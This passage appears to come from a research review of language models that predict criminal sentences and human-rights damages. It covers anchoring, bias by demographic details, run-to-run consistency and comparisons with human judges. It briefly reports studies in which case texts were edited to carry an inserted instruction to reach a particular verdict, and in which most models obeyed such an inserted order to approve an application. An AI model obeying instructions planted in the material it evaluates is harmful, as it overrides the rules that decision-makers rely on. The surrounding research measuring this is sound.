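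Cases with many applicants show how this happens. In one case with 90 applicants, the Court awarded €12,500 in total and Qwen3.5-Plus predicted €450,000, or exactly €5,000 each. In another, with 195 applicants, the Court awarded €7,500 and the model predicted €1.5 million. That single prediction adds about €515 to the average error over all 2,897 cases.

The Court often sets one amount for a whole group, or awards money to some applicants and none to others, but someone who doesn't know this could reasonably guess a per-person sum. The step-by-step prompt included an instruction not to multiply by the number of applicants, which may be one reason it reduced GPT-5.4's error from €25,438 to €16,266.

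The agents could look up legal guidance, typical past awards and similar cases in up to 12 steps, but still did worse than the constant guess. Cases against Russia make up a quarter of the test but account for about 62% of the MiniMax agent's total error. More than half of these cases ended in no award and nearly three-quarters had several applicants, the two situations the models handle worst.

Showing a model up to five earlier cases with their awards had mixed effects. It cut the error of GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, from €16,748 to €11,674, but raised GPT-5.4's from €16,266 to €22,051. Shorter input helped more often. When Pu and colleagues replaced the facts with a summary averaging about 100 words, GPT-5.4's error fell to €14,384, although Qwen3.5-9B's rose by about €1,000. So part of the difficulty for some models is finding the relevant details in a long judgment.

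### What the near-tie with a constant guess means

A near-tie with a constant guess could mean that the models are weak, that they lack information the Court had, or that the facts don't determine the award. Pu and colleagues tested whether missing information was the cause by giving the two agents the applicants' claims and the Court's reasoning about compensation, with the final amount still hidden. The errors fell to €8,810 for Qwen3.5-Plus and €8,819 for MiniMax, about half their previous size, and both agents recognised almost every zero award.

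Nearly all of that improvement came from the zero awards. Once an agent gets those right, its remaining error must come from the 1,944 positive awards. For the MiniMax agent, that error averages about €13,100 per award, compared with about €13,900 without the extra information. Missing information thus explains most of the agents' failures to recognise a zero award, but very little of their average error on the size of positive awards.

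The models' weaknesses explain some of the remaining error. A lawyer who knew the Court's practice would not multiply €5,000 by 90, and a forecaster who knew how often the Court awards nothing would lower most predictions.

These weaknesses can't easily explain why CatBoost, ModernBERT and the similar-case method all ended up within €300 of one another. The three work very differently, and all learned from the Court's awards. Their agreement suggests a limit on how well the permitted information can predict awards, at least with about 10,000 training cases. The Court doesn't have to explain why it chose €6,000 over €8,000, and as Pu and colleagues acknowledge, several amounts may be defensible on the same facts.

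ECtHR-NPD has only one award per case, so researchers can't use it to measure how wide that defensible range is. They could estimate the range by asking several panels of experienced human rights lawyers to set awards from the same files. If the panels typically differed by €2,000 or €3,000, CatBoost's median error of €2,315 would be about as good as a prediction could get. Disagreement between panels could not plausibly explain a prediction of €450,000 where the Court awarded €12,500.

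## Experiments that change the case and watch the figure

When several sentences or awards are defensible, the gap between a model's figure and the court's reveals little about how the model reached its figure. Researchers can instead give the model a case, change one element and nothing else (a perturbation), ask again, and compare the two answers. The figure should change if the element is legally relevant and otherwise stay the same.

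The defendant in the earlier example stole goods worth 30,200 yuan, where 30,000 yuan counts as a "huge" amount. A model might sentence him to 45 months. That sentence should fall if the case is changed to add that he has repaid his victims, and stay the same if it is changed to add that he grew up in a village. Neither test requires knowing whether 45 months was right.

A model has to pass both the tests where an edit should change the figure and the tests where it shouldn't. A program that always answered "12 months" would pass every test with an irrelevant edit, and one that answered at random would pass nearly every test that only checks whether the figure changes. Researchers also need to repeat the unedited case, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a change after an edit may not be caused by the edit.

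### Edits to legally relevant facts

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of test in *Which Changes Matter?* They wrote 8,000 short criminal cases, averaging about 135 Chinese characters, and then edited them. Some edits changed a legally relevant fact, such as whether the defendant acted on purpose, how badly the victim was hurt, or whether it was self-defence. Others left the correct legal outcome unchanged. They compared their own solver-based system with a baseline model, GPT-5.2, from late 2025.

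After edits that should have changed the outcome, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 for changing its answer and 0.69 for naming the right statutes. The first score counts any change, including a switch to a different wrong statute, so the model repeated its old answer in about a quarter of these cases.

GPT-5.2 did far worse when the answer should have stayed the same, giving exactly the same set of statutes in only 5.7% of cases. But these edits were attacks, such as an irrelevant expert opinion or an instruction to reach a particular verdict, which are much harsher than a change of wording. The measure is also strict, since adding or dropping one statute counts as a change. A score that gives credit for partly correct sets was 0.40, so the attacked answers were often partly right.

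Neither result concerns a number, because Chen and colleagues converted every answer in these tests into a list of statutes. They measured prison terms only on unedited cases from two other datasets, where GPT-5.2's root mean square error, an average that gives extra weight to large misses, was 14.5 months on one and 28.5 on the other. A list of statutes can also hide a change that matters greatly to the defendant. For example, a theft that becomes "huge" moves up to the range of three to ten years but still falls under article 264.

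### An amount that crosses a threshold

No published study appears to have moved only the crime amount across a legal threshold and recorded the resulting prison term. Chen and colleagues list "amount threshold" among their edits but pool the results with those for other facts. The gap is serious because a missed threshold is one of the most likely causes of a large sentencing error.

Researchers could easily test whether a model applies a 30,000-yuan sentencing threshold by changing the total in one theft case from 29,800 yuan to 30,200. As a control, they could change it from 24,800 to 25,200, an increase of the same size that crosses no threshold. A model that has only learned that bigger thefts bring longer sentences would react about equally to both changes.

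The sentence wouldn't have to rise sharply at the threshold, though. A judge could reasonably give 34 months for 29,800 yuan and 36 for 30,200, since the two crimes are almost the same. The clearest failure would be a term under three years for 30,200 yuan when the case contains no legal ground for going below the minimum. Running the same cases with a local threshold of 50,000 yuan would show whether the model had applied the threshold or guessed correctly.

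*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. It tested eight models on loan, hospital triage and grade appeal decisions, with written rules for each. One loan scenario required a credit score of at least 680, and the researchers raised the applicant's score from 672 to 700, which should turn a refusal into an approval. In four loan and triage scenarios, the models made the correct new decision 97–100% of the time. In two grade appeals that depended on whether documents were good enough, they did so only 44% and 55% of the time. The models could therefore apply a numerical threshold reliably when the prompt stated it, but a model asked to propose a criminal sentence often has to supply the local threshold itself.

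### Dice before a shoplifting sentence

Irrelevant numbers can also affect a judgment. Psychologists call a number an anchor if it pulls a later judgment towards itself. The best-known legal demonstration is *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006). In one of its experiments, junior lawyers read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time and threw dice to determine the sentence the prosecutor would demand. The dice were loaded to give either three or nine months.

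In one experiment, lawyers threw dice to set the prosecutor's sentencing demand. Those who threw a three gave an average of 5.28 months on probation, and those who threw a nine gave 7.81. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), a review of this research, reports that 79% of the participants had nevertheless described the demand as irrelevant to their decision. In another experiment, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience also gave longer sentences after a high demand than after a low one, even though the instructions said the number was random.

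In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) adapted the dice experiment for Jev, a model made by TypeSafe. Jev assigns probabilities to a fixed set of options instead of writing text, so that other software can use the result directly. The options were sentences on a scale from three to nine months, and the researchers took the probability-weighted average as the implied sentence. For example, if Jev gave 50% to six months and 50% to eight, the implied sentence would be seven months.

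Each prompt said that someone had tossed two dice, gave their sum, and then presented the same shoplifting case. Between 30 September and 5 October 2026, the researchers collected 500 responses for each sum from 2 to 12. The mean implied sentence was 6.248 months after a sum of 3 and 6.550 months after a sum of 9. It fell slightly between sums of 2 and 4, then generally rose, reaching 6.811 months at 12.

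Jev's sentences differ by 0.302 months, or about nine days, between sums of 3 and 9, compared with 2.53 months for the lawyers. The difference is 5% of the six-month gap between the anchors for Jev and 42% for the lawyers.

These percentages do not show that Jev resists anchors better than lawyers do. The lawyers met the number as a prosecutor's demand, whereas Jev's prompt only mentioned it in passing. The lawyers could also go outside the range of the anchors, and their sentences ran from one month to twelve, while Jev's scale ran only from three to nine. Jev also barely favoured any sentence over the others. Its confidence, which is 100% when all the probability falls on one option, averaged at most 17.6% for any sum and was only 0.8% for a sum of 12. An even split across the scale would average six months, so averages slightly above six may reflect a nearly even spread of probability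 more than an assessment of the crime.

With so many responses, chance is not a plausible explanation for the shift, which has a 95% confidence interval of 0.287 to 0.318 months. But all 5,500 responses concern one case, and the shift could be larger or smaller for a robbery or a fraud.

### Anchors in models that write text

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 ordinary language models on 100 short questions, none of them about sentencing. Forty came with an irrelevant number. For instance, the prompt might mention that a slot machine had stopped on 114 and then ask what a pelican weighs. The other 60 first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, then asked for the answer. The table shows how often some of the models' answers shifted by an amount that was both large and statistically reliable.

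| Model | Year | Irrelevant number | Higher-or-lower question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2024 | 61.1% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 29.0% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 12.8% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 15.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 2025 | 5.0% | 33.3% |

The slot machine usually didn't shift stronger models' answers, but the higher-or-lower question still shifted about a third of them. That question is closer to what happens in court, where a judge hears a demand and considers whether it is too high. The results for irrelevant numbers may also overstate anchoring, because Huang and colleagues measured how far an answer moved without checking whether it moved towards the number.

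It is unclear whether better models will solve the problem. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning models were less prone to anchoring. It also cites Lou and Sun (2026), who found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or told the model to ignore the number.

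Anchoring also seems to depend on the task. In a pricing scenario, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025) found an anchoring index of 13% for GPT-4o, 6% for GPT-4.5 and none for the other models, which gave the same answer every time. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts. Seven gave reliably lower scores when the prompt included details of an earlier evaluation.

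### Demands from prosecutors and claimants

Englich describes experiments in which experienced human trial judges moved towards a sentence proposed by a first-year computer science student, and others in which a spectator's shout of "Give him five years in jail!" had a similar effect. Court files also show that judges give the prosecution's request a lot of weight. In civil cases, larger claims lead to larger awards, and even a legal cap on damages can raise awards by serving as an anchor.

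No published experiment seems to have varied a prosecutor's demand and recorded the sentence a language model gives. In March 2026, *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* stated that research had not yet explored how judges' known biases show up in language models in judicial settings. The nearest test comes from business. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to recommend a product's price and found that a price suggested in the prompt shifted the recommendation.

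The effect of a demand in court is harder to interpret than the effect of a dice roll, because a demand can contain real information. The prosecutor has read the file, and a claimant's figure may rest on actual losses, so it is sensible to move a sentence or award somewhat towards the demand.

Researchers could separate a number's sensible influence from anchoring by attributing the same number to different sources. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* uses this design for other kinds of estimates, attributing the number to either a random generator or a reliable source. In a sentencing test, the prompt could present nine months as the prosecutor's demand in one version and as the result of a dice throw in another. Any effect of the dice throw on the model's sentence would be pure anchoring. If the prosecutor's demand had no greater effect, the model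 would be treating an informed opinion like a random number.

### Public opinion and labour compensation

The largest test of social pressure is in *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, a 2026 conference paper by Xie, He and colleagues. They took 10,000 Chinese judgments in labour disputes from 2019 to 2021 and removed the judges' reasoning and rulings. They then asked five models, most of them small and from 2024, to list what the employer owed. A script added up the items, so poor addition can't explain the results.

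Each model handled the cases under two prompts. The baseline prompt told it to act as a judge and decide strictly by labour law. The other prompt contained public opinion statistics drawn from 309,642 comments on the video platform Douyin. For each of five topics, such as workers' income, it gave the number of comments, the share that were negative, and how much users had engaged with them. Between 74% and 86% of the comments on each topic were negative.

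The researchers measured deviation as the model's award minus the court's, divided by the court's. A deviation of 0.5 means the model's award was 50% higher than the court's. The last column of the table, calculated from their averages, shows how much the model's award rose relative to the court's.

| Model | Deviation, baseline prompt | Deviation, opinion prompt | Rise in award |
|---|---|---|---|
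| farui-plus (legal model) | 0.851 | 2.874 | 109% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.818 | 1.649 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.518 | 0.784 | 18% |
| ChatGLM-4-9B | 1.263 | 1.460 | 9% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 0.396 | 0.476 | 6% |

All five models awarded too much under the baseline prompt and even more under the opinion prompt. The opinion statistics may not have caused the increase, because according to Xie and colleagues they "replaced the original judicial context" in the prompt. If that context was the instruction to apply labour law strictly, the models no longer had that instruction. If it included facts of the case, they also had less to base an award on. Losing either the instruction or the facts could raise the awards by itself. A cleaner test would keep the whole baseline prompt and add either the opinion statistics or an equally long passage of neutral statistics.

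The increase for farui-plus also depends heavily on one group of workers. The overall figures are simple averages over nine occupational groups. For workers in elementary occupations, such as cleaners and labourers, the model's deviation rose from 0.37 to 15.68. Without that group, its average would rise from 0.91 to 1.27. For service and sales workers, the deviation fell from 4.16 to 0.66, so the awards came closer to the courts'. The median deviation across the groups still rose from 0.37 to 1.18, which suggests a real increase, but a much smaller one than the increase in the overall average.

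Dividing by the court's award makes such extremes likely. If a court awarded 500 yuan and a model awarded 100,000, the deviation would be 199, and one such case would add about 0.2 to the average of a group of 1,000.

Another of the paper's measures is even less stable. It divides the error under the opinion prompt by the error under the baseline prompt. Suppose a court awarded 20,000 yuan, and a model gave 20,010 under the baseline prompt and 22,000 under the opinion prompt. The model's award rose by about 10%, but the ratio is 2,000 divided by 10, or 200. The ratio can be enormous when the baseline answer is almost exactly right, so it doesn't measure how much more an employer would have to pay. Even DeepSeek V2.5, whose awards hardly moved, averages 62, and farui-plus averages 560.

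### The defendant's sex, household registration and wealth

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested how personal and procedural details affect prison terms. They took 1,100 Chinese judgments and drew up 65 labels for these details, from the defendant's sex to whether the court broadcast the trial online. In each judgment, they found or added the sentence that gave the detail and replaced it with alternatives, which produced 177,100 versions. They left out cases in which a detail could matter legally, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

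The researchers tested 16 models, mostly small or medium-sized ones without built-in reasoning. On average, altering a detail changed the outcome in more than 15% of judgments, even with the models' randomness setting at zero. Some of this may be noise, since outputs can vary even at that setting, so the researchers also tested whether each detail moved sentences consistently in one direction. They compared versions of the same judgment, so differences in the seriousness of the crimes cancelled out.

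With 96 comparisons per model and a 10% significance threshold, about ten would look significant by chance. Fourteen of 15 models had more significant results than chance could plausibly explain. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, but the victim's age in only one. Where sex had an effect, the models generally gave women shorter terms. They tended to give longer terms to defendants with a rural household registration, a status that Chinese authorities assign to families. Earlier research found both patterns in the decisions of human judges and jurors, so the models may have learned them from real cases.

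A statistically significant effect can be small. The analysis uses the logarithm of the prison term, so a coefficient of 0.05 would raise a 36-month sentence to about 38 months. With around a thousand judgments per comparison, a test can detect quite small effects, and counting significant results doesn't show how many months they add to a sentence.

The models' sentences also differed from the courts' by 64.9 months on average. This is a separate problem, because a model could treat men and women identically and still be wrong by five years for both.

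Hu and colleagues found that more accurate models were more biased, and suggest that a model picks up unfair patterns as it learns to predict real judgments. Part of the reason may simply be that erratic answers make any bias harder to detect. They found fewer significant biases in models with less consistent answers, and fewer again when they increased the randomness. So a more accurate model may be no more biased than a weaker one, but its bias may be easier to detect. Comparing the size of the effect in months across models would help settle this.

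In *JUDICIOUS*, Dai and Lin (2025) ran a similar test on six Chinese-language models with up to 13 billion parameters. They added details such as age, wealth, appearance and sexual orientation to 550 cases, making 7,150 new versions. They scored only the charge, because most of the models were too inaccurate on prison terms. Nearly all the details changed the rate of correct charges by less than four percentage points. The exception was a legal model, Lawyer-LLaMA, whose rate fell by 57 points when the text described the defendant as pretty. Almost all its answers in those cases named a lighter charge or none that the researchers could classify, so the description may simply have confused the model.

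### Longer sentences for heterosexual defendants

*Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* (2026) analysed 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six models. On average, the models recommended longer sentences for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants, the opposite of what many people would expect. The gap was concentrated in scenarios where sexual orientation was prominent. Adding general legal principles to the prompt narrowed the gap but did not close it.

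None of the models' explanations mentioned sexual orientation, so a judge or lawyer who read the reasoning behind a single recommendation would have seen no sign of the bias. Researchers detected it only by comparing versions of a case.

This pattern probably doesn't come from court records. Chinese judgments, for instance, rarely mention sexual orientation, yet Hu and colleagues found that it could affect the sentences models gave in Chinese cases too. Models may instead have acquired the pattern when developers trained them to avoid discriminating against minorities. Two other results fit this explanation. In *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text* (2024), five models tended to favour gay, lesbian and pansexual people over heterosexual people, and disfavoured white people. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* reports a bias against white defendants in mock sexual assault trials. But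 none of these studies compared a model before and after such training, so this explanation remains a guess.

### Emotional stories in decisions with written rules

Chun and Elkins wrote nine scenarios with explicit rules and clear right answers, then added emotional stories that should not affect the answer. In the loan scenario, the applicant's credit score is below the minimum, and the prompt adds an account of housing insecurity and personal danger. For comparison, they replaced the story with a neutral passage of about the same length, such as one about a botanical garden.

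The eight models included GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all from 2025, and gave 16,564 usable responses. The stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.4), and more intense stories had no larger effect. The two answers differed in 2.9% of 6,734 matched pairs, and these differences split almost evenly between more and less favourable decisions, as random variation would produce.

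The effect stayed negligible when the researchers removed the prompts' original instruction to ignore such stories, and also when they placed the story among the facts of the case. Seven of the eight models did, however, follow an order inserted in the prompt to approve the application regardless.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) reported a similar result in a legal setting. They gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal and varied both the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not.

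### Why a story had less effect than a number or a trait

The rules probably explain much of the difference. If a loan requires a score of 680, an applicant with 672 doesn't qualify, however sympathetic their case. A sentencing range of three to ten years allows many answers, and the law doesn't specify exactly how much each fact should count, so a dice throw or a mention of wealth can influence the sentence without breaking any rule.

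The form of the answer also affects what an experiment can detect. A yes-or-no decision changes only if an influence is strong enough to reverse it, whereas a figure in months can move by a week. Jev returns probabilities along with its choice, so small shifts are visible. Imperatrice and colleagues asked it whether to continue a poor investment, and it refused in all 2,000 responses. But mentioning money already spent raised the probability it gave to investing from about 1% to 6% or 7% in one version, and from zero to about 9% in another. In a test of whether describing outcomes as losses encourages risk, the wording raised the probability of the risky option by an average of 34 points in one version, but Jev still chose the safe option 97% of the time. Someone who saw only its choices would have concluded that the wording hardly mattered. The loan and triage models may also have had small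 shifts that a yes-or-no answer couldn't reveal.

The studies also differ in other ways. An anchor gives the model a competing figure, often in the same unit as the answer, which an emotional story does not. Chun and Elkins controlled for the length of the prompt, but the labour study did not. Many of the models in the labour and fairness studies were older or smaller, although age alone is a weak explanation because Hu and colleagues found no improvement in newer models.

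A single experiment could separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the answer's form. Researchers could add the same emotional stories and neutral passages to a theft case with a sentencing range of three to ten years. They would ask some models for the sentence in months and others only whether it should exceed five years. If the stories changed the number of months but seldom changed the yes-or-no answer, the form of the answer would explain much of the apparent robustness. Researchers would need to choose the stories carefully, because remorse or a sick child at home can be a lawful reason for a shorter sentence.

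## Model sentences compared with those of human judges

A past judgment contains only one judge's sentence, so researchers who want to know how much judges differ have to give the same case to many judges. They can then give that case to language models and compare the two sets of sentences.

### The University of Haifa study of 123 judges

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a University of Haifa study, compares the sentences given by 123 retired judges with those given by models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers tried three kinds of prompt: one with no examples, one with a few, and one that asked the model to reason step by step.

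The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. Every model also came closer to the judges' average than the judges did. The researchers conclude that properly prompted models can be more accurate than human judges, but two cases are a narrow basis for this, since a model could do well on both and badly on a fraud or burglary case.

The measure also favours any model that gives consistent answers. Suppose five judges sentence the same offender to 24, 30, 36, 48 and 72 months. Their average is 42 months, and their sentences differ from it by 14.4 months on average. A model that always answers 54 months differs from it by 12 months, so it scores better than the judges, although four of the five gave a shorter sentence.

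Squared distances show why:

average squared distance = (model's average − judges' average)² + variance of the model's answers

For the judges as a group, the first term is zero by definition, so their whole score, 288 in this example, comes from disagreeing with one another. The 54-month model scores 12², or 144, and any model that always gave the same answer would beat the judges if that answer were within 17 months of their average. The study's two main findings are therefore closely linked, because low variance alone lowers a model's score.

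The researchers accept that nobody knows the correct sentence, and call the judges' average a "conservative benchmark". They argue that a model that beats the judges on this benchmark is also closer to any plausible correct sentence. This is true of a model that matches the average exactly, because a group's average is never further from a given number than its members are on average. It can be false for a model that misses the average. If the correct sentence in the example is 30 months, the five judges are off by 14.4 months on average, and the 54-month model is off by 24.

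Models don't always do better than people in this kind of comparison. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes a test in which people and models judged the ordinary meaning of words, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. The typical person's answers differed from the group's average by 21 to 23 points, compared with 19.7 for GPT-4.1 and 22.9 for Claude Opus 4.1.

### The Haifa pilot on real cases

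An earlier Haifa project compared models' sentences with those that courts had imposed in real criminal cases. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026) reports that the two correlated strongly and were similarly severe overall. The models' answers were also consistent across repeated runs of the same model and across different models. Gazal Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph (2024) posted the data in October 2024 as *AI and Human Judges DATA 171024.csv*, so the models are at least two years old.

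A strong correlation is easier to reach when the cases differ greatly in seriousness. If a set contains both shoplifting and murder, a model can correlate well with the courts just by telling the two apart, but it might still do poorly on 20 similar burglaries. A model can also match the courts' average sentence without matching individual sentences, for example if it is a year too harsh in half the cases and a year too lenient in the other half.

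*AI in terrorism sentencing* found that AI predictions in attempted murder cases from Israeli civilian and military courts were close to the actual sentences overall, but that the details of individual cases caused significant difficulties.

### Correlation, consistency and accuracy

Suppose the judges' average sentences in four cases are 12, 24, 36 and 60 months. The table compares three imaginary models. The correlation is Pearson's, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.

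| Model | Answers in one run | Correlation | Change between runs | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1.5 times the judges' average | 18, 36, 54, 90 | 1 | None | 16.5 months |
| Three months too high or too low at random | 15, 21, 39, 57 | 0.99 | Up to 6 months | 3 months |
| Always 30 months | 30, 30, 30, 30 | Undefined | None | 15 months |

The first model's sentences correlate perfectly with the judges' and stay the same when a case is repeated, but they are wrong in every case. The model that always answers 30 months, whatever the facts, is slightly more accurate. The most accurate of the three is the only one that gives different answers to the same case.

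Models can be consistent and still differ from people. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models 25 questions about legally reasonable quantities, 20 times each. They also surveyed 500 members of the public. About half answered the same questions, and the rest gave ideal quantities. At least half of the models' answers for the length of a typical police traffic stop were exactly 15 minutes, while the public's median was 12. The median answer for how long an employer may stop a former employee from working for competitors was 12 months for the models and 6 for the public.

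The models' answers varied more on how long the government may detain an immigrant in order to deport them. Their median answer was 90 days and the public's was 10, but the models' answers typically differed from their median by 60 days, compared with 8 days for the public. The public respondents were not judges, and a gap between their answers and a model's doesn't show which is closer to the law.

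### How disagreement among judges limits accuracy

In the example with five judges, a dataset of past judgments would record only the sentence of the judge assigned to the case. If each judge is equally likely to be assigned, the best single prediction is the median, 36 months, which misses by 13.2 months on average. No system given only the facts can do better on average, and it can match the recorded sentence exactly only one time in five. A system also given the judge's name could beat this limit by basing its predictions on that judge's habits, but this would not make its sentences fairer.

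*Could AI play a role in the justice system*, a 2022 page from Victoria University of Wellington, described a statistical model, simpler than a language model, that predicted sentences with an average error of 12 months. It asked how this error compares with the variation among human judges. If judges usually differed by a month or two, most of the error would come from the model, but if they differed as much as the five judges in the example, nobody could expect a lower error.

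Researchers can use the 123 judges' sentences to calculate the lowest average error that any predictor could reach on the two Haifa cases, which they can't do with benchmarks that have only one sentence per case.

### The judges' average as a standard

Averaging cancels out differences between judges, but it keeps any error they share. If high demands from prosecutors lead most judges to give longer sentences, as the anchoring experiments suggest, the average rises too. The average can also be a sentence that no judge supports. Suppose half the judges think an attack was planned and give 72 months, and the other half think it was spontaneous and give 24. The average is 48 months, which fits neither view of the facts.

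Higher courts can also change a trial judge's sentence. In *The challenges of being imperfect*, an interview study of judges and prosecutors, one judge said that higher courts had changed most of the judge's sentencing decisions, usually to make the sentences longer, and recalled fewer than ten reductions in 23 years. The average of this judge's original sentences would be lower than the average after appeal.

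Scholars also disagree about whether models should be compared with existing practice. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a book chapter, responds to the legal scholar Chiao, who would compare computers with the present system rather than with an unrealistic ideal. The chapter accepts that a modest improvement is worth having, but argues that nobody can call a change an improvement without saying what the ideal is. Someone who mainly wants equal treatment would count less variation as an improvement, while someone who believes that courts punish rape too lightly would see a model that reproduces the judges' average as preserving the problem.

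### One theft, three models

Even if one model sentences consistently, another may give a different sentence. Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025), in *Bias or Justice?*, wrote indictments in Polish for the theft of a smartphone from a shop and asked three openly available models for a verdict. Each experiment used 50 to 100 indictments that differed in only one respect, such as the defendant's name and sex. The table gives the average prison terms in months.

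| Model | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8.86 | 6.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.00 | 5.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.97 | 4.48 |

Mixtral gave men terms 78% longer than Gemma did for the same crime. Its answers for men ranged from 0 to 40 months, with a median of 6 and at least a quarter at 12 months or more. None of the differences between men and women in this table was statistically significant.

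Some of the variation may come from how the researchers extracted the figures. Their prompt asked for a verdict without specifying a format, and they then used Mixtral to find the figures and corrected some by hand. The paper's results by birthplace are harder to rely on, because the averages listed for Mixtral and Llama match to within a hundredth or two of a month, which looks like a copying error.

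The Haifa pilot's finding that different models agreed may be consistent with these results. If Mixtral's sentences were 78% longer than Gemma's in every case, the two sets of sentences would still correlate perfectly. The Polish study used a single crime, so it shows differences in severity that a ranking of many crimes could hide. It also tested smaller models than the commercial ones.

### Different answers to an identical question

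Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. They took 500 US federal appeals that had split the judges two to one, and had OpenAI's o1 model summarise each case with the names changed and both sides' arguments presented equally strongly. They then asked each of three other models 20 times which party should win, with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero.

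Of three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named different winners in different runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The researchers could not inspect the companies' systems, but suggest that different servers may round numbers slightly differently or add them in a different order. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model produces, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them, only differences in the weight given to the arguments.

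These percentages count a question as unstable if even one answer in 20 differs from the rest, so they are not the chance that a second answer will contradict the first. If a model favoured one party 97% of the time, the question would still have about a 46% chance of being counted as unstable. GPT-4o and Gemini had many questions on which only one or two answers differed.

The models also agreed with one another more than with the courts. GPT-4o and Claude picked the same party 79% of the time, but each matched the court's decision in only 53–54% of answers. Gemini matched it in 46%, below the 50% expected from chance. One possible reason is that the summaries tilted some questions towards the losing side.

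The instability in these appeals is compatible with the consistency that the Haifa studies found. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose questions that had divided experienced judges, and a model must choose one party, so a slight change in how it weighs the arguments can reverse the answer. The same change might alter a prison term by only a month or two. The Haifa study of 123 judges also measured consistency relative to people, and a model's answers can vary from run to run but still vary much less than people's do. A sentence could still change sharply if it depended on a close yes-or-no question, such as whether an attack was planned.

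Large benchmarks can hide such jumps. Hu and colleagues ran each model three times on ChJGBench, and GPT-5.4's average score for penalty length had a standard deviation of 0.001. The benchmark has about 1,000 criminal cases, so if changes in separate cases are independent, the average varies about 32 times less than the score for a single case. The typical change in a single case could then be about 0.03 for GPT-5.4 and about 0.13 for Qwen3-Max, whose average varied by 0.004. A model could also alternate between 9.6 and 15 months for a 12-month sentence without changing its score, because both answers are wrong by the same ratio.

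Tests of somewhat newer models also found inconsistency. An article in the National Law Review describes tests in which GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were given legal tasks repeatedly, and concludes that the assumption of consistency "rests on unstable ground". *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, which included two versions of ChatGPT 5, concludes that variation across models and outputs limits how courts can use LLMs for now.

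Repeating the same prompt also misses the variation caused by users wording their requests differently. *The effect of prompt framing on AI-generated sentencing recommendations* (2026) gave six AI systems the same aggravated assault case and found that the framing of the request changed the recommended sentence. Two court clerks who worded their requests differently could therefore get different sentences, even from a model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt.

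### Equal treatment or one repeated error

The case for low variance is that a sentence should depend on the crime, not on which judge hears it. If the five judges in the earlier example shared 1,000 identical cases equally, 200 offenders would get two years and 200 would get six. A model that always gave 42 months would remove that difference without changing the total time served. Judges might welcome such a reference point, since many of those interviewed for *The challenges of being imperfect* felt abandoned when making decisions, with no structured guidance or overall data on sentences.

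The argument against using a consistent model is that it repeats its mistakes. The 54-month model would also treat all 1,000 offenders alike, but each would serve a year more than the judges' average, or 1,000 extra years in total. Individual judges' errors partly cancel out, and an unusually harsh sentence stands out on appeal, whereas a model's error would not stand out if every sentence contained it.

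*Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* compared Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decision-makers in 150 parole cases. The models agreed with the human decisions in 56–68% of cases, and their recommendations consistently leaned towards rehabilitation for sexual, drug and violent offences. Whether this lean is an error depends on whether the human decisions were right.

A constant error is easier to correct than a random one, since a court that knew its model's sentences were always a year too long could subtract a year. But the court would need a trusted set of sentences to measure the error against, and it would have to measure again whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

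## What training, retrieval and calculation tools change

Researchers have tried to reduce these errors by training models on decided cases, letting them look up rules and earlier judgments, and using ordinary software for part of the work. Most of the resulting systems do better than the models they were built on. But the simplest part of a method often produces most of the improvement, and switching to a newer model can reduce errors more than the method does.

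### Training on the correct amount

Reinforcement learning only needs a way to score answers, so it suits compensation claims with one correct amount. *Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* used it to train LexPam, which is based on a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on LexNum rose from 18.78% to 60.65%.

The researchers first gave the 2,965 training questions to a larger model with 7 billion parameters. The questions it answered correctly formed the first stage of LexPam's training, and the ones it got wrong formed the second. In the first stage, the reward for an answer was:

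reward = correct + 0.1 × format

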